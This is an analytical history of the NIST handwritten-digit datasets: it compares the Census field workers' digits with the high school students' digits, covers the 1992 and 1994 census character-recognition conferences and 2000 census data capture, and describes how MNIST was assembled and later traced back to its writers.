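Grother also compared the two sets with statistics that don't depend on a recognition program. The simplest is total variance, which adds up how much each of the 1,024 pixels varies from image to image. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix *R*, and also the sum of its eigenvalues. A pixel that is black in half the images has a variance of 1, the highest possible, and one that is always white has a variance of 0.

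For digits, the total variance was 576 in SD3 and 637 in TD1, about 11% higher. Grother's derivation shows that the average squared distance between two images is twice the total variance, and each pixel on which two images disagree adds 4 to the squared distance. Two randomly chosen field workers' digits therefore differ on average in about 288 of their 1,024 pixels, and two students' digits differ in about 318.

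This confirms that the students' digits were more varied as images, but more variation does not necessarily make them harder to read. The total variation includes differences between digits, such as a 0 and a 1, which make recognition easier, as well as differences in how people write the same digit, which often make it harder.

The letters show how misleading the total can be:

| Total variance | SD3 (field workers) | TD1 (students) |
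|---|---|---|
| Digits | 576 | 637 |
| Capitals | 734 | 650 |
| Lower-case letters | 740 | 638 |

The field workers' capitals varied more than the students', yet the program read them more accurately when it was trained and tested on the same group. Grother suggested that the field workers varied more in how they wrote each letter, but also made different letters more distinct from one another. For lower-case letters, the field workers' set had 16% more variance, but the two groups were almost equally difficult. The group with more total variance was harder to read for digits, but not for capitals.

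A second statistic, the Bhattacharyya bound, does take into account which character each image shows. It estimates how much two groups of images overlap. Suppose an ideal program has to sort an equal mix of field workers' sixes and students' sixes by group. The bound is an upper limit on the program's error rate, which would be 50% if the two sets of sixes were identical, because the program could only guess.

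To calculate it, Grother assumed that each group of images follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve extended to many dimensions. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the average images of the two groups, *R*₁ and *R*₂ their covariance matrices, and *R*₁₂ the average of those two matrices. Then:

*B* = ⅛(*μ*₂ − *μ*₁)ᵀ*R*₁₂⁻¹(*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) + ½ ln[det *R*₁₂ / √(det *R*₁ · det *R*₂)]

overlap = exp(−*B*)

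The first term of *B* measures how far apart the average shapes are, and the second measures how differently the shapes vary around their averages. When the groups are identical, both terms are zero and the overlap is 100%. Guessing between two equally likely groups is wrong only 50% of the time, so the maximum error rate is half the overlap.

Grother compared each digit across the two sets and found overlaps from 45% for the 6 to 75% for the 8. Halving these figures gives the maximum rate at which an ideal program would assign a digit to the wrong group, which is 22% for the 6 and 37% for the 8. Both rates are better than guessing, so the two sets contain measurably different versions of each digit. Most of the difference came from the second term, so the average shapes were fairly similar but people in the two groups departed from them in different ways.

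Grother made the same calculation for pairs of different digits. Fours and nines overlapped the most, and ones stood clearly apart from everything else. If fours and nines overlapped more among the students than among the field workers, that would help to explain why the students' digits were harder. But the report describes the table's entries in two conflicting ways. According to the text, one half of the table covers pairs within SD3 and the other half covers pairs within TD1, while according to the caption, every entry compares a digit from SD3 with a digit from TD1. The figures for fours and nines are 16.3% in one half and 8.4% in the other, and no one can attribute the higher figure to the students without knowing which description is correct.

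Another weakness is the assumption of normal distributions, which Grother called "certainly untrue" for images made only of black and white pixels. The percentages are therefore rough. Even exact percentages would show only that the images in the two sets differed, not which set was harder or whether the difference came from the writers or from NIST's two segmenters.

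## Was it really the writers that made the difference?

SD3 and TD1 differed in more than who wrote the digits. NIST used different programs to cut up the two sets of forms, and only the field workers could choose whether to return theirs. Either difference might make the students' digits look harder than the field workers'. Grother wrote in his chapter of the August 1992 conference report by Wilkinson and colleagues that the hypothesis of differing writer populations "has not been proven". In the separate version of January 1993, he called it "only a possible conclusion".

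### Crossed sevens

The best evidence for a real difference in writing habits is the crossed seven, which Grother described as "far more abundant" in TD1, without giving a count. A segmenter can lose a crossed seven but can't add a bar to a plain one, so if TD1 does have many more of them, the likely reason is that more of the students crossed their sevens.

Kodak's two entries, which according to Wilkinson and colleagues differed only in the crossed sevens added to one training set, allow a rough estimate of how much this habit mattered. The extra sevens cut the error rate on the students' digits from 4.74% to 4.08%. TD1 has 58,646 digits, so:

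mistakes without the extra sevens: 4.74% × 58,646 ≈ 2,780

mistakes with the extra sevens: 4.08% × 58,646 ≈ 2,393

reduction: 2,780 − 2,393 = 387

The ten digits are about equally common in TD1, so it has roughly 5,900 sevens. If all the corrected answers were sevens, the new examples fixed between 6% and 7% of the sevens in TD1. That is a large effect for one habit in one digit, but the new examples removed only about a seventh of Kodak's mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes must have been on digits that any program would find difficult, and others may have come from student habits that Kodak had not identified.

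Participants at the meeting suspected that such habits vary by region. One asked NIST to say where in the country and the world its samples came from, so that programs could take advantage of "handwriting dialects". The students all attended one local school, so a habit common among them might not be common among American students in general.

### Gaps in the training set

AEG cut its error rate on the students' digits from 3.43% to 2.9% by replacing SD3 with its own training data. That is about 310 fewer mistakes, a 15% reduction, which is close to Kodak's.

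AEG was based in Konstanz and sold machines for reading postal addresses and forms. Its collection may well have included styles that American field workers seldom used, perhaps including the crossed seven. But Wilkinson and colleagues describe it only as an internal database, so nobody can tell from their account which examples made the difference.

The result shows that SD3 was not the best available training set for this test, but it doesn't show why. A collection can lack a certain shape because its writers never wrote it, because the people who wrote it did not return their forms, or because the segmenter failed to isolate it. AEG's error rate would have fallen in any of these cases. Poor coverage is therefore compatible with the other explanations, each of which could have caused it. Kodak's result is better evidence about the cause because Kodak added one known shape.

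The design of the program also affected how much the gaps mattered. AT&T trained one of its entries on about 220,000 digits from SD3, nearly the whole set, and it misread only 3.16% of the students' digits. Grother's program, trained on digits from the same source, misread 6.8%. Both programs compared each new image with stored examples, but AT&T's used a measure of distance that allowed for some common distortions, such as a shift in the digit's position. A program of this kind can match a new digit to a stored one even when the images do not line up exactly, so it may need fewer examples of each style. A good part of Grother's error rate therefore comes from his program and not from the difference between the two groups of writers.

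### Who returned the forms

Wilkinson and colleagues report that 3,400 field workers were asked for a sample, while Wilson and colleagues report 3,000. Since 2,100 replied, the response rate was either 62% or 70%, and a large minority of those asked are missing from SD3.

This could have made SD3 neater in two ways. People willing to copy out a whole page of characters may write more carefully than others, so the sample may have favored neat writers. The same person may also write more carefully on a form for an employer than on one for a class exercise. If the second effect was large, the field workers' everyday digits might have looked much like the students'. Geist thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public filling in a census form, which would make TD1 the more realistic test.

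The evidence for either effect is indirect. Wilson and colleagues argue that the field workers were clearly highly motivated because they filled in the forms and sent them back. Returning the forms shows that they were willing to do the task, but not that they took more care over each digit. SD3 contains no handwriting from the people who did not reply, so we can't tell from it whether they wrote less neatly.

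General carelessness among the students also fits poorly with the results for letters. The form put the number boxes above the two alphabets, so a bored student would presumably have been at least as careless by the time they reached the letters. Yet Grother's program made no more errors on the students' lower-case letters than on the field workers' once it was trained on the right group. Motivation could still have had some effect, but only if it made digits harder to read without doing the same to lower-case letters.

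### Digits that never reached the disc

NIST obtained 53,449 digits from the field workers and 58,646 from the students, out of a possible 65,000 from each group of 500 writers. Grother attributed the difference mainly to touching characters, which the older segmenter could not separate.

If the missing digits were mostly hard ones, part of the gap between the two sets would come from NIST's software. Because of this possibility, Grother thought it reasonable to conclude that the digits in SD3 were cleaner than those in TD1, but not that the field workers had written more neatly than the students.

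He did not estimate how hard the missing digits would have to be, but his figures are enough to do so. When his program learned from the same group that it was tested on, it misread 1.7% of the field workers' digits and 3.8% of the students'. Suppose that a better segmenter had recovered enough digits from the field workers' forms to match the students' total:

digits to add: 58,646 − 53,449 = 5,197

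mistakes on the existing SD3 digits: 1.7% × 53,449 ≈ 909

mistakes needed for an error rate of 3.8%: 3.8% × 58,646 ≈ 2,229

mistakes needed among the added digits: 2,229 − 909 = 1,320

error rate needed on the added digits: 1,320 ÷ 5,197 ≈ 25%

If the program had misread about a quarter of the added digits, the field workers' digits would have been as hard as the students'.

A rate of 25% is about fifteen times the rate on the digits that SD3 does contain, but it is not impossible. AEG's program misread about 28% of the tenth of the students' digits that it was least confident about, so the missing digits would have to be nearly as difficult as those. Some of them probably were, because a digit cut away from its neighbour may lose part of a stroke or keep part of the neighbour's. But when two digits touch, the older segmenter can lose both even if each is easy to read, so the missing digits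 are less likely to have been as hard as the calculation requires.

The calculation applies only to intrinsic difficulty. An error rate of 3.8% on the field workers' digits would eliminate the 2.1-point difference between the groups, but it would not directly affect the 3.0 points added by the mismatch between training and test writers. Those points come from error rates on the students' digits, so adding digits to the SD3 test blocks would not change them. Adding digits to the training set might lower the 6.8% error rate on the students' digits, since the program would have messier examples to compare them with, but Grother's figures don't show by how much.

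Segmentation also depends partly on the writers, because some people habitually let their digits touch more often than others do. Grother suggested that the two groups might differ in this habit. If so, the older segmenter would have removed more digits from a group that often joined them. NIST used a different segmenter for each group, so the number of digits lost doesn't show how often either group's digits touched.

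### What the letters suggest

Grother thought the letters weakened the case that the writers were the cause. The same people had written the digits and the letters on the same forms. If the students were simply a more varied group, their letters should also have been harder to recognize, but they were not consistently harder.

The argument is some evidence against the idea that the students wrote worse in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that they wrote certain characters differently. A person who crosses their sevens may write an ordinary *g*, and a group can have several ways of writing digits without having more ways of writing letters. Grother's letter results also show that training on one group and testing on the other hurt performance whichever group was used for training, as one would expect if the groups had different habits.

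The letters create a similar difficulty for the segmentation explanation, although Grother did not discuss it. The older segmenter lost letters as well as digits, and in about the same proportion:

| | Possible from 500 forms | Obtained for SD3 | Obtained for TD1 | SD3 shortfall as a share of the possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 65,000 | 53,449 | 58,646 | 8.0% |
| Capitals | 13,000 | 10,790 | 11,941 | 8.9% |
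| Lower-case letters | 13,000 | 10,968 | 12,000 | 7.9% |

If losing 8% of the digits made the field workers' digits look much easier than they were, losing 8% of the lower-case letters should have made their letters look easier too. But the two groups' lower-case letters were about equally hard. Segmentation could still explain the digit results, but probably only if the students' lower-case letters were easier than the field workers' on the original forms and the missing letters hid the difference.

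The two kinds of loss may not be fully comparable. Ten field workers lost their entire lower-case alphabet, which accounts for 260 of the 1,032 missing lower-case letters. Twenty lost all their capitals, which accounts for 520 of the 1,151 missing capitals. Losing a whole alphabet removes the easy letters as well as the hard ones, so the missing letters may have been easier on average than the missing digits.

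### Cutting every form with the same program

To remove the problem, Grother proposed that NIST cut up the field workers' forms again with the newer segmenter and check the results by the same procedure it had used for the students' forms. This would produce a larger version of SD3, with many of the digits that the older segmenter had lost. NIST could then repeat the comparison with TD1.

If the error rate within the field workers' group rose from 1.7% to nearly 3.8%, segmentation would account for the difference in intrinsic difficulty. If it hardly rose, something else must be the cause. Training on the new set and testing on the students would also show whether the missing digits had contributed to the extra errors from training on one group and testing on the other. But the test could not separate habit from motivation, because it would use the same forms from the same volunteers.

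In 1996, Wilson and colleagues reported a related test of a newer NIST system on all 3,669 forms in SD19, the collected edition of NIST's handwriting samples. The system found the boxes, cut out the characters and identified them, so the field workers' and students' forms went through the same segmenter. Its digit classifier had been trained on the handwriting of 499 people who belonged to neither group. The table shows results for the field workers, combined across the four parts into which SD19 divides their forms, and for two other groups of writers whose digits were not in the classifier's training data.

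| Writers | Forms | Digits read correctly | Digits misread | Digits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field workers | 2,100 | 96.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Students | 500 | 93.7% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Other writers, not used in training | 570 | 96.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Other writers, used in training | 499 | 97.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The system misread the students' digits twice as often as the field workers', even though it segmented both sets of forms in the same way. It failed to extract about the same share of digits from each group, so missed digits were not the main reason for the students' lower score. The use of two segmenters in 1992 therefore can't fully explain the gap, though it may have widened it.

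A newer version of the system recovered more of the field workers' digits without misreading a larger share. The older version had missed 3.0% of the digits on their forms and misread 3.9%, while the newer one missed 0.6% and misread 2.8%. Wilson and colleagues credit most of the improvement to a better segmenter, because earlier studies had found the two versions' classifiers about equally accurate when they had to answer every time. The lower error rate is mild evidence against the view that the lost digits were exceptionally hard. It isn't conclusive, because a better segmenter also damages fewer of the other digits, which could hide a high error rate on the recovered ones.

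The scoring may have counted students' copying mistakes as system errors. The totals come to exactly 130 digits per form, which suggests that Wilson and colleagues compared the system's answers with the digits the form asked for. If so, a student who copied a 3 as an 8 would have produced an error even if the system read the 8 correctly. If the students copied less accurately than the field workers, part of the gap in the table comes from copying mistakes rather than from the shapes of their digits.

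The 1996 test also differs from Grother's proposal because Wilson and colleagues tested a classifier that had learned from neither the field workers nor the students. If the 499 training writers had habits closer to those of the field workers, part of the students' 5.5% error comes from that mismatch rather than from intrinsic difficulty. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless describe the students as "known to be statistically more difficult to recognize", which is more definite than anything Grother had claimed about the writers. Their table supports this description for a classifier trained on other people. To learn whether it also holds for a classifier trained on students, they would have had to train the same classifier on each group in turn, using digits from the same segmenter.

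## What did NIST and the Census Bureau change in the next test?

At the 1992 meeting, participants had asked for data that would have helped to explain the gap between the two groups of writers. Christopher Burges and Thomas Vogl of the organising committee compiled eighteen suggestions, noting that these came from individuals and not from a majority. Four of them concerned the choice of writers:

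- NIST should split TD1 into a training part and a test part.
- NIST should run two tests, one with training and test characters from the same population and one with characters from different populations, because both situations occur in practice.
- NIST should say which part of the country and the world the writers came from.
- NIST should supply an index of writers, because one person usually fills in a whole form and a program could make use of that.

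Splitting TD1 would have let every participant train on some students and test on others, as Grother did.

The participants agreed on most points when they planned a second conference. Geist and colleagues report that the participants wanted training data more like the test data, and many more writers. They overwhelmingly chose real answers from the 1990 census over forms designed to test segmentation.

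NIST and the Census Bureau acted on all three wishes in the Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference, which ended with a meeting in February 1994. They did not run a second test with different populations, so the results don't show how much the mismatch had hurt performance in 1992.

### Why the organisers moved on from single characters

The organisers had come to regard recognising separate characters as an essentially solved problem. Geist supported this view by comparing how well programs and people read the students' characters.

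He was the person who had classified the first 10,000 digits of TD1 in 1992, at about one digit a second (the figure of two in the first conference report was wrong). He declined to classify 122 of them and got about 35 of the rest (0.35%) wrong. These add up to 157, so the 1.57% error rate in the first report evidently counts the digits he declined as mistakes.

A technician later went through all the digits in TD1, then returned to the ones he had rejected, with no time limit. He finally rejected 0.56% and got 0.45% of the others wrong, so he agreed with NIST's labels on about 99% of the students' digits.

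When few digits were rejected, the best programs made more than twice as many mistakes as people did. Geist argued that people's greater accuracy had no economic value, because programs were fast and gave a fairly reliable confidence score for each answer. He expected the best results from having a program read everything and a person reread, for example, the tenth of the characters with the lowest confidence. On capitals, the best programs did about as well as the technician or better. "Solved" therefore meant good enough to compete with clerks working at normal speed, and Geist called that conclusion tentative.

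### Reading answers about people's jobs

The new test used the long form of the 1990 census, which went to about 17 million households. Three of its questions asked what kind of business a person worked in, what kind of work they did, and what their main duties were. NIST gives "hospital", "registered nurse" and "patient care" as a possible set of answers. The organisers cut out the part of the page with these three questions and called it a miniform. They left out the employer's name because the law protects it, and checked the other answers for anything that might identify someone.

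A program had to find each answer, separate its characters, recognise them, and return the text in capitals without correcting the writer's spelling. NIST supplied dictionaries, so a program that read WAITFR, for example, could look for the most similar entry and return WAITER.

NIST compiled the dictionaries mainly from 132,247 forms from the 1980 census. For each question it made a list of single words, a long list of every phrase that occurred, and a short list of phrases that occurred at least twice. The short lists had about 8,000 phrases each and the long ones between 46,000 and 62,000. As NIST issued the training discs, it added their answers to the dictionaries. This imitated a real census, in which the office has the previous census's answers and learns new ones during the count.

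The training and test handwriting now came from the same source, but the dictionaries still came mostly from answers people had given ten years earlier. CGK, a company in Konstanz, measured the effect of the older dictionaries. It had people type out the test answers, added the missing words and phrases to its dictionaries, and ran its correction step again on the same recognition results. The share of wrong answers fell from 50.5% to 38.1%. A census office could not do this, because it would have to know the answers in advance.

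A bigger dictionary can cause more errors, because it contains more wrong entries that resemble the right one. IDIAP, a Swiss research institute, combined known words into about 150,000 plausible phrases, which covered 87% of the test answers. A dictionary of 20,000 phrases covered only 66% but produced fewer errors.

### Odd rolls for training, even rolls for testing

The Bureau had photographed the census forms onto microfilm and packed the rolls in boxes. For the conference it took the 25th box of long-form film from each of its seven processing offices, 644 rolls in all. A coin toss assigned the odd-numbered rolls to training and the even-numbered ones to testing, so the training and test images came from the same boxes.

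The film produced poor images. The scanner used one setting per roll to decide which shades counted as black, although quality varied within a roll. A fold in the form also often cast a shadow across the questions. Some participants dropped out after seeing the results. The committee worried that it was testing how well software cleaned up images more than how well it read them, so it added a second test using the original paper.

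Only the office in Jeffersonville, Indiana, had kept its paper forms. These forms came from Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and parts of Missouri, so the paper test covered a much smaller region than the film test. The Bureau pulled about 28,000 forms that matched images already chosen from the film and scanned them with equipment that adjusted to each page.

| Disc | Purpose | Miniforms from microfilm | Miniforms from paper |
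|---|---|---|---|
| SD11 | Training | 12,500 | none |
| SD12 | Training | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| SD13 | Test | 3,000 | 3,000 |

These counts come from Geist and colleagues. NIST's catalogue also lists 12,500 microfilm miniforms for SD12, possibly through confusion with SD11. Each miniform has three answers, so each of the two tests had 9,000 answers. The Bureau took only one image from each form, so the collection had far more writers than the 2,600 of 1992.

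### Ten sets of results

Twenty-five organisations agreed to take part, but seven withdrew and eight more never sent results. Of the remaining ten, eight met the deadline of 15 December 1993 and two were late.

NIST scored the results in two ways. The field error rate is the share of accepted answers that differ in any way from the correct text. It treats DRIVES TRUCK as a complete failure if the form says DRIVES TRUCKS. The field distance rate gives credit for the characters that are right:

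field distance rate = (missing + added + substituted characters) ÷ (all of those errors + correct characters)

In this example one character is missing and twelve are correct, counting the space, so the distance rate is 1/13, or 7.7%.

The table gives results for the four organisations that did best on the paper test, and for the clerks who had typed the same answers into the Bureau's computers during the 1990 census.

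| | Field error, paper, none rejected | Field error, paper, half rejected | Field distance, paper, none rejected | Field error, microfilm, none rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Research Institute of Michigan | 39.7% | 6.3% | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| CGK | 50.5% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 60.7% |
| IDIAP | 52.6% | 16.8% | 33.4% | not entered |
| Buffalo research centre | 58.7% | 38.7% | 37.3% | not entered |
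| Census clerks | 8.5% | not available | 1.6% | not available |

The other four on-time organisations got between 72% and 85% of the paper answers wrong with their best entries.

Even the best program was far worse than the clerks when it had to answer every time, but it could still save them work. Geist and colleagues simulated an office in which clerks typed only the 60% of answers for which the Michigan program had the lowest confidence. The combination got 8.34% of the answers wrong, against 8.58% for the clerks alone. Its mistakes were not the same as the clerks', however, and nobody had worked out whether they would do more or less harm to the census.

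Five organisations entered both tests on time, and the field error rates of their best entries were 9 to 15 points higher on microfilm. Poor images are an obvious cause, but the answer keys differed too. For the paper test, two people typed each answer independently and a third settled any disagreement. The microfilm test used the clerks' original typing from 1990, which the paper test had shown to be wrong for about 8.5% of answers. If the microfilm key was equally unreliable, and its mistakes were unrelated to the program's, the effect on the Michigan program would be:

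correct answers marked wrong: 8.5% × 60.3% ≈ 5.1 points

That is half of the program's 10.3-point rise. The true effect is probably smaller, because clerks tend to mistype messy answers that a program would also misread.

Geist thought the hardest step was cutting the answers into characters. IBM, NIST and the University of Bologna had submitted results from before dictionary correction, which had distance rates of 50% to 55%. In 1992 the same organisations had misread 15% to 20% of separate lower-case letters. He calculated that joined-up writing, which made up 6% of the characters, could not account for a threefold rise. But other differences between the tests weaken the comparison and may explain some of the rise. The 1992 writers had copied out characters for a test of machine reading, while the people filling in census forms were answering questions. The new scans had 200 dots per inch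 instead of 300.

### Which requests did the organisers meet?

| Request in 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Split TD1 into training and test parts | NIST sold it whole as SD7, and listed it among the sets that entrants in the second conference might have trained on |
| Run one matched and one mismatched test | Both tests, on film and on paper, were matched |
| Say where the writers came from | NIST and the Bureau described the regions in general terms |
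| Identify the writers | The published contents of the discs include no index of writers |
| Test whole words and supply dictionaries | NIST did both |
| Send practice material well in advance | The first training disc went out about three months before the test |
| Supervise the test | Participants again worked unsupervised |
| Let others take the test later | NIST offered to score results from anyone who bought the test disc |

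The missing index matters because dividing the film by roll did not guarantee that the training and test sets had no writers in common. Census workers filled in forms for households that had not returned one, and the same worker's forms could have ended up on both odd and even rolls. A program might then have been tested on the handwriting of some of the same people it was trained on. Geist and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

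The index would also have helped programs compare handwriting across forms. Programs could already compare handwriting within a miniform, since one person normally wrote its three answers, but every program in the conference read each answer separately.

### Handwriting recognition in the 2000 census

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004), the 2000 census was the first in which the Bureau used high-speed character recognition on respondents' handwriting. Its history of the system begins with commercial products that the Rochester Institute of Technology tested in 1993 and 1995, followed by a 1997 contract with Lockheed Martin. It is unclear how much the NIST conferences influenced these choices.

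People typed the answers that the program read with low confidence, as envisaged at the conferences. The Bureau had also redesigned the forms to give each letter a separate space and to use a background colour that the scanner could ignore. The 1990 forms had neither feature because the Bureau had designed them for clerks.

In a sample that Rochester's research company checked, the program correctly read 99.6% of the written answers it accepted. GAO's *2000 Census* (2000), a letter from Congress's auditors, gives about 99.3% for the first stage of the work, against a target of 98%. But the program accepted only 78.9% of written answers overall. In the second stage, which covered the social and economic questions on the long form, it accepted 64.8%, leaving more than a third for people to type. So Ruggles and Magnuson could be right that clerks still had too much to key, even though the program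 was highly accurate on the answers it accepted.

The typing also affected the timetable. According to GAO, tests in late 1999 showed that the Bureau could not process the forms fast enough to deliver the population counts on time. It had to capture the data for those counts first and return to the remaining long-form answers later, at an estimated extra cost of $45 million.

The acceptance rate also depended on who had filled in the form. In the first stage, the program accepted 83.1% of written answers on forms that households had mailed back, but 79.2% on forms completed by census workers. The Rochester evaluators suspected that faint marks and incomplete erasures from the workers' pencils caused the difference. One request at the 1992 meeting was for NIST to record what each person had written with.

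## How did MNIST mix the two groups of writers?

Participants at the 1992 meeting asked NIST to split the students' digits into a training part and a test part. NIST never did, so Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun did it themselves at AT&T Bell Laboratories. By the summer of 1994, they had put the digits from half of the students into a new training set and those from the other half into a new test set, and had filled up both sets with digits from Census field workers. They called the collection MNIST, for "modified NIST". Burges had sat on the conference committee. Yadav and Bottou credit Larry Jackel, who also worked at the laboratory, with instigating the project.

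### What AT&T saw before the mixing

The AT&T group had already outgrown two collections of digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of programs by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes the first as 1,200 digits from twelve friends of the researchers. Programs soon read more than 99% of its test digits correctly, so it could barely separate good programs from better ones. The second came from handwritten postal codes and had 2,007 test digits. An error rate of 3% meant only 60 mistakes, so luck could easily decide a comparison between two programs. The Postal Service had also asked AT&T not to pass the digits on, and other laboratories had to cut up the postal codes themselves. NIST's discs were much larger, and every laboratory could work from the same images.

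Many competitors in 1992 had checked their programs on a validation set, a part of the training data that a developer holds back. LeCun and colleagues write that these competitors had error rates below 1% on validation sets from SD3 but did "much worse" on TD1. They give no figure for TD1 and don't say which competitors they mean. At the conference, AT&T's entry trained on SD3 misread 3.16% of the students' digits in TD1. If AT&T was among the competitors with validation errors below 1%, its error rate more than tripled on TD1.

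Some of that rise may have come from how the competitors chose their validation sets, rather than from the students' handwriting. SD3 keeps each person's digits together, but a developer who sets aside images at random will leave most people with digits in both the training and the validation set. That makes validation easier than a test on new writers, even if the new writers are also field workers. LeCun and colleagues don't say how the competitors chose their validation sets. Grother, who kept the writers apart, got 1.7% on field workers' digits, though his program was also simpler.

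LeCun and colleagues contrast "paid US census workers" with "uncooperative high school students". Geist suggested only that the students might have been less motivated.

### Why AT&T mixed the sets

LeCun and colleagues give a practical reason and a theoretical one. The practical reason is that a program usually does best on the kind of data it was tuned for. They accept that training and test data can differ in a real application, but they think it is prudent, and usually possible, to guard against such a difference.

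They considered the theoretical reason more serious. Most of their methods relied on structural risk minimisation, a principle for deciding how complex a program should be. A program's capacity is roughly the number of settings it can adjust during training. A program with too little capacity cannot represent all the ways people write a 4, while one with too much can fit accidental details of the training images that do not recur in new ones. The developer therefore matches the capacity to the amount and complexity of the training data.

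This works only if the new images come from the same source as the training images. A developer who has only field workers' digits can find the capacity that works best for other field workers' digits, but not for students' digits. LeCun and colleagues concluded that they could not use all of their methods on the NIST data as NIST had divided it.

Their work on neural networks shows the kind of adjustment they meant. They had designed a network called LeNet 1, with about 3,000 adjustable settings, to suit the postal digits. It had an error rate of 1.7% on MNIST. Since MNIST had many more training examples, they built a larger network, LeNet 4, with about 17,000 settings, and the error rate fell to 1.1%. Because the training and test images came from the same mixture of writers, they could take the lower error rate as a sign that the larger network suited the data better. On NIST's original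 sets, a larger network might have done better on the field workers' digits but worse on the students'.

The best-known reason for mixing the writers appears in *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which people downloaded MNIST. LeCun, Cortes and Burges argue there that sensible conclusions from learning experiments require a result that is "independent of the choice of training set and test" among all the samples. NIST's sets fail this requirement. Grother's program misread 6.8% of the test digits when it was trained on field workers' digits and tested on students', but only 3.5% when he exchanged the groups. If both sets contain the same mixture of writers, exchanging them should change the error rate only slightly.

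The requirement is about how the samples are divided, so it does not depend on why the two groups differ. The web page says SD3 is cleaner and easier because Census employees wrote it, whereas high school students wrote the other set. Grother had called this explanation unproven, partly because NIST had used a different segmenter for each group. Building MNIST did not require settling the question, because each of its two sets contains digits from both groups of writers, and therefore from both segmenters. Mixing balanced the two possible causes without separating them.

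### Building the two sets

Bottou, Cortes and colleagues (1994), in *Comparison of classifier methods*, were the first to describe MNIST in print. The makers chose the digits as follows:

1. They used NIST's record of who had written each test image to put the students' scrambled digits back in order by writer.
2. They assigned the first 250 students to the training set and the other 250 to the test set. This gave them nearly 30,000 digits for each.
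3. They filled up the training set to 60,000 with field workers' digits, starting from the first image in SD3.
4. They filled up the test set to 60,000 in the same way, starting from image 35,000.

The starting point in the last step helped to keep the training and test writers apart. According to Yadav and Bottou, the training set's share of SD3 ends at image 30,949, so the makers left 4,050 images unused before the test set's share begins. SD3 groups its images by writer, and *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* gives 148 as the largest number of digits from any one writer, so no field worker could have ended up in both sets.

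MNIST's makers assigned each writer to either the training set or the test set, taking the writers in order instead of at random. If the order of the forms was related to handwriting, for example because NIST numbered the students class by class, the two sets could differ slightly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says the makers "reshuffled" the two sources before splitting them. A reader could take this to mean that they pooled the images and divided them at random, which would have put most writers into both sets.

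NIST had stored each digit in a square of 128 × 128 black or white pixels. The makers then shrank the digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels without changing its proportions, so a digit 60 pixels tall and 40 wide would become 20 tall and about 13 wide. Each new pixel would then cover a block of nine old ones, and if five of the nine were black, it would become a medium grey. The grey levels preserve some of the detail that a small black-and-white image would lose.

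Finally, the makers placed the digit in a square of 28 × 28 pixels so that its centre of mass was in the middle. The centre of mass is the average position of the ink, with darker pixels counting for more:

horizontal centre = sum of (pixel value × horizontal position) ÷ sum of pixel values

The vertical centre works the same way. A 9 has more ink near the top, so this method places it lower than centring its outline would. Burges and Cortes had first centred the digits by their outlines, and LeCun made the version that became standard. The scaling removed differences in overall size, so one person's unusually small digits no longer stood out for their size. But it didn't remove differences in shape, such as the bar on a crossed seven.

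MNIST's makers published all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 of the test images. Yadav and Bottou suggest that the full test set may have been annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 test images were later lost.

### Tracing the digits back to their writers

The published files give each image and its label but not its writer. Yadav and Bottou identified the writers by trying to recreate MNIST from NIST's images and then matching their copies to the originals.

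The published recipe specified which digits to use, but was vague about how to crop, shrink and centre them. The two began with an unusual method of shrinking images that Bottou remembered from old AT&T software. Programs trained on their first version performed much like those trained on MNIST, but they could not reliably match its individual images to MNIST's. Many people write nearly identical digits, so only the exact pattern of grey pixels could identify the right image.

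They began with easy cases, such as the lightest zero in each set, and adjusted their program until the greys agreed. Next they measured the distance between every pair of images and used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs up two collections so that the total distance is as small as possible and no image is used twice. They inspected the worst pairs, corrected the program and repeated the process. During one inspection, they found that their training set had an extra zero because NIST's collection contained the same image twice and the makers of MNIST had removed the duplicate.

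The final matches are very close. On the distance measure Yadav and Bottou used, two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are 255 apart. Half of the matched training pairs differ by 8.7 or less, and the worst pair differs by 17.3. For 147 of the 60,000 pairs, they first had to shift one image by a pixel. Their reconstruction, QMNIST, includes replacements for the 50,000 lost test digits.

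The table compares what the makers wrote on their web page with what later researchers found by tracing the images. The number of writers comes from *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, which uses Yadav and Bottou's data. The other traced figures come from Yadav and Bottou.

| | Makers' web page | Traced |
|---|---|---|
| Students' digits in the training set | 30,000 | 29,050 |
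| Field workers' digits in the training set | 30,000 | 30,950 |
| Writers in the training set | about 250 | 539 |
| Students' digits in the published test set | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| Field workers' digits in the published test set | 5,000 | 4,999 |
| Position of the students' digits in the published test set | last | first |

Most of the differences are small, but the figure of 250 writers for the training set is less than half the true number, probably because the makers counted only the students. The other 289 writers were field workers. The full test set of 60,000 had 535 writers, of whom 285 were field workers. MNIST as first built therefore used all 500 students but only 574 of the 2,100 field workers.

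The order of the training images could also matter to anyone who doesn't shuffle them, because programs often learn from small batches of consecutive images. Students' and field workers' digits alternate for the first 58,100 images. The students' digits are in random order, but the field workers' digits follow NIST's order, which keeps each person's digits together. In a batch of 100, about 50 images would come from many different students and the other 50 probably from one field worker. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images before training.

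### Which half of the test set is which?

On the MNIST page, LeCun, Cortes and Burges wrote that the first 5,000 test images came from NIST's original training set and were "cleaner and easier" than the last 5,000, which came from its original test set. A copy of the page printed in 2010, *The MNIST Database*, has the same note but lists only LeCun and Cortes as authors. Yadav and Bottou found the opposite order, with students having written the first 5,001 images and field workers the remaining 4,999.

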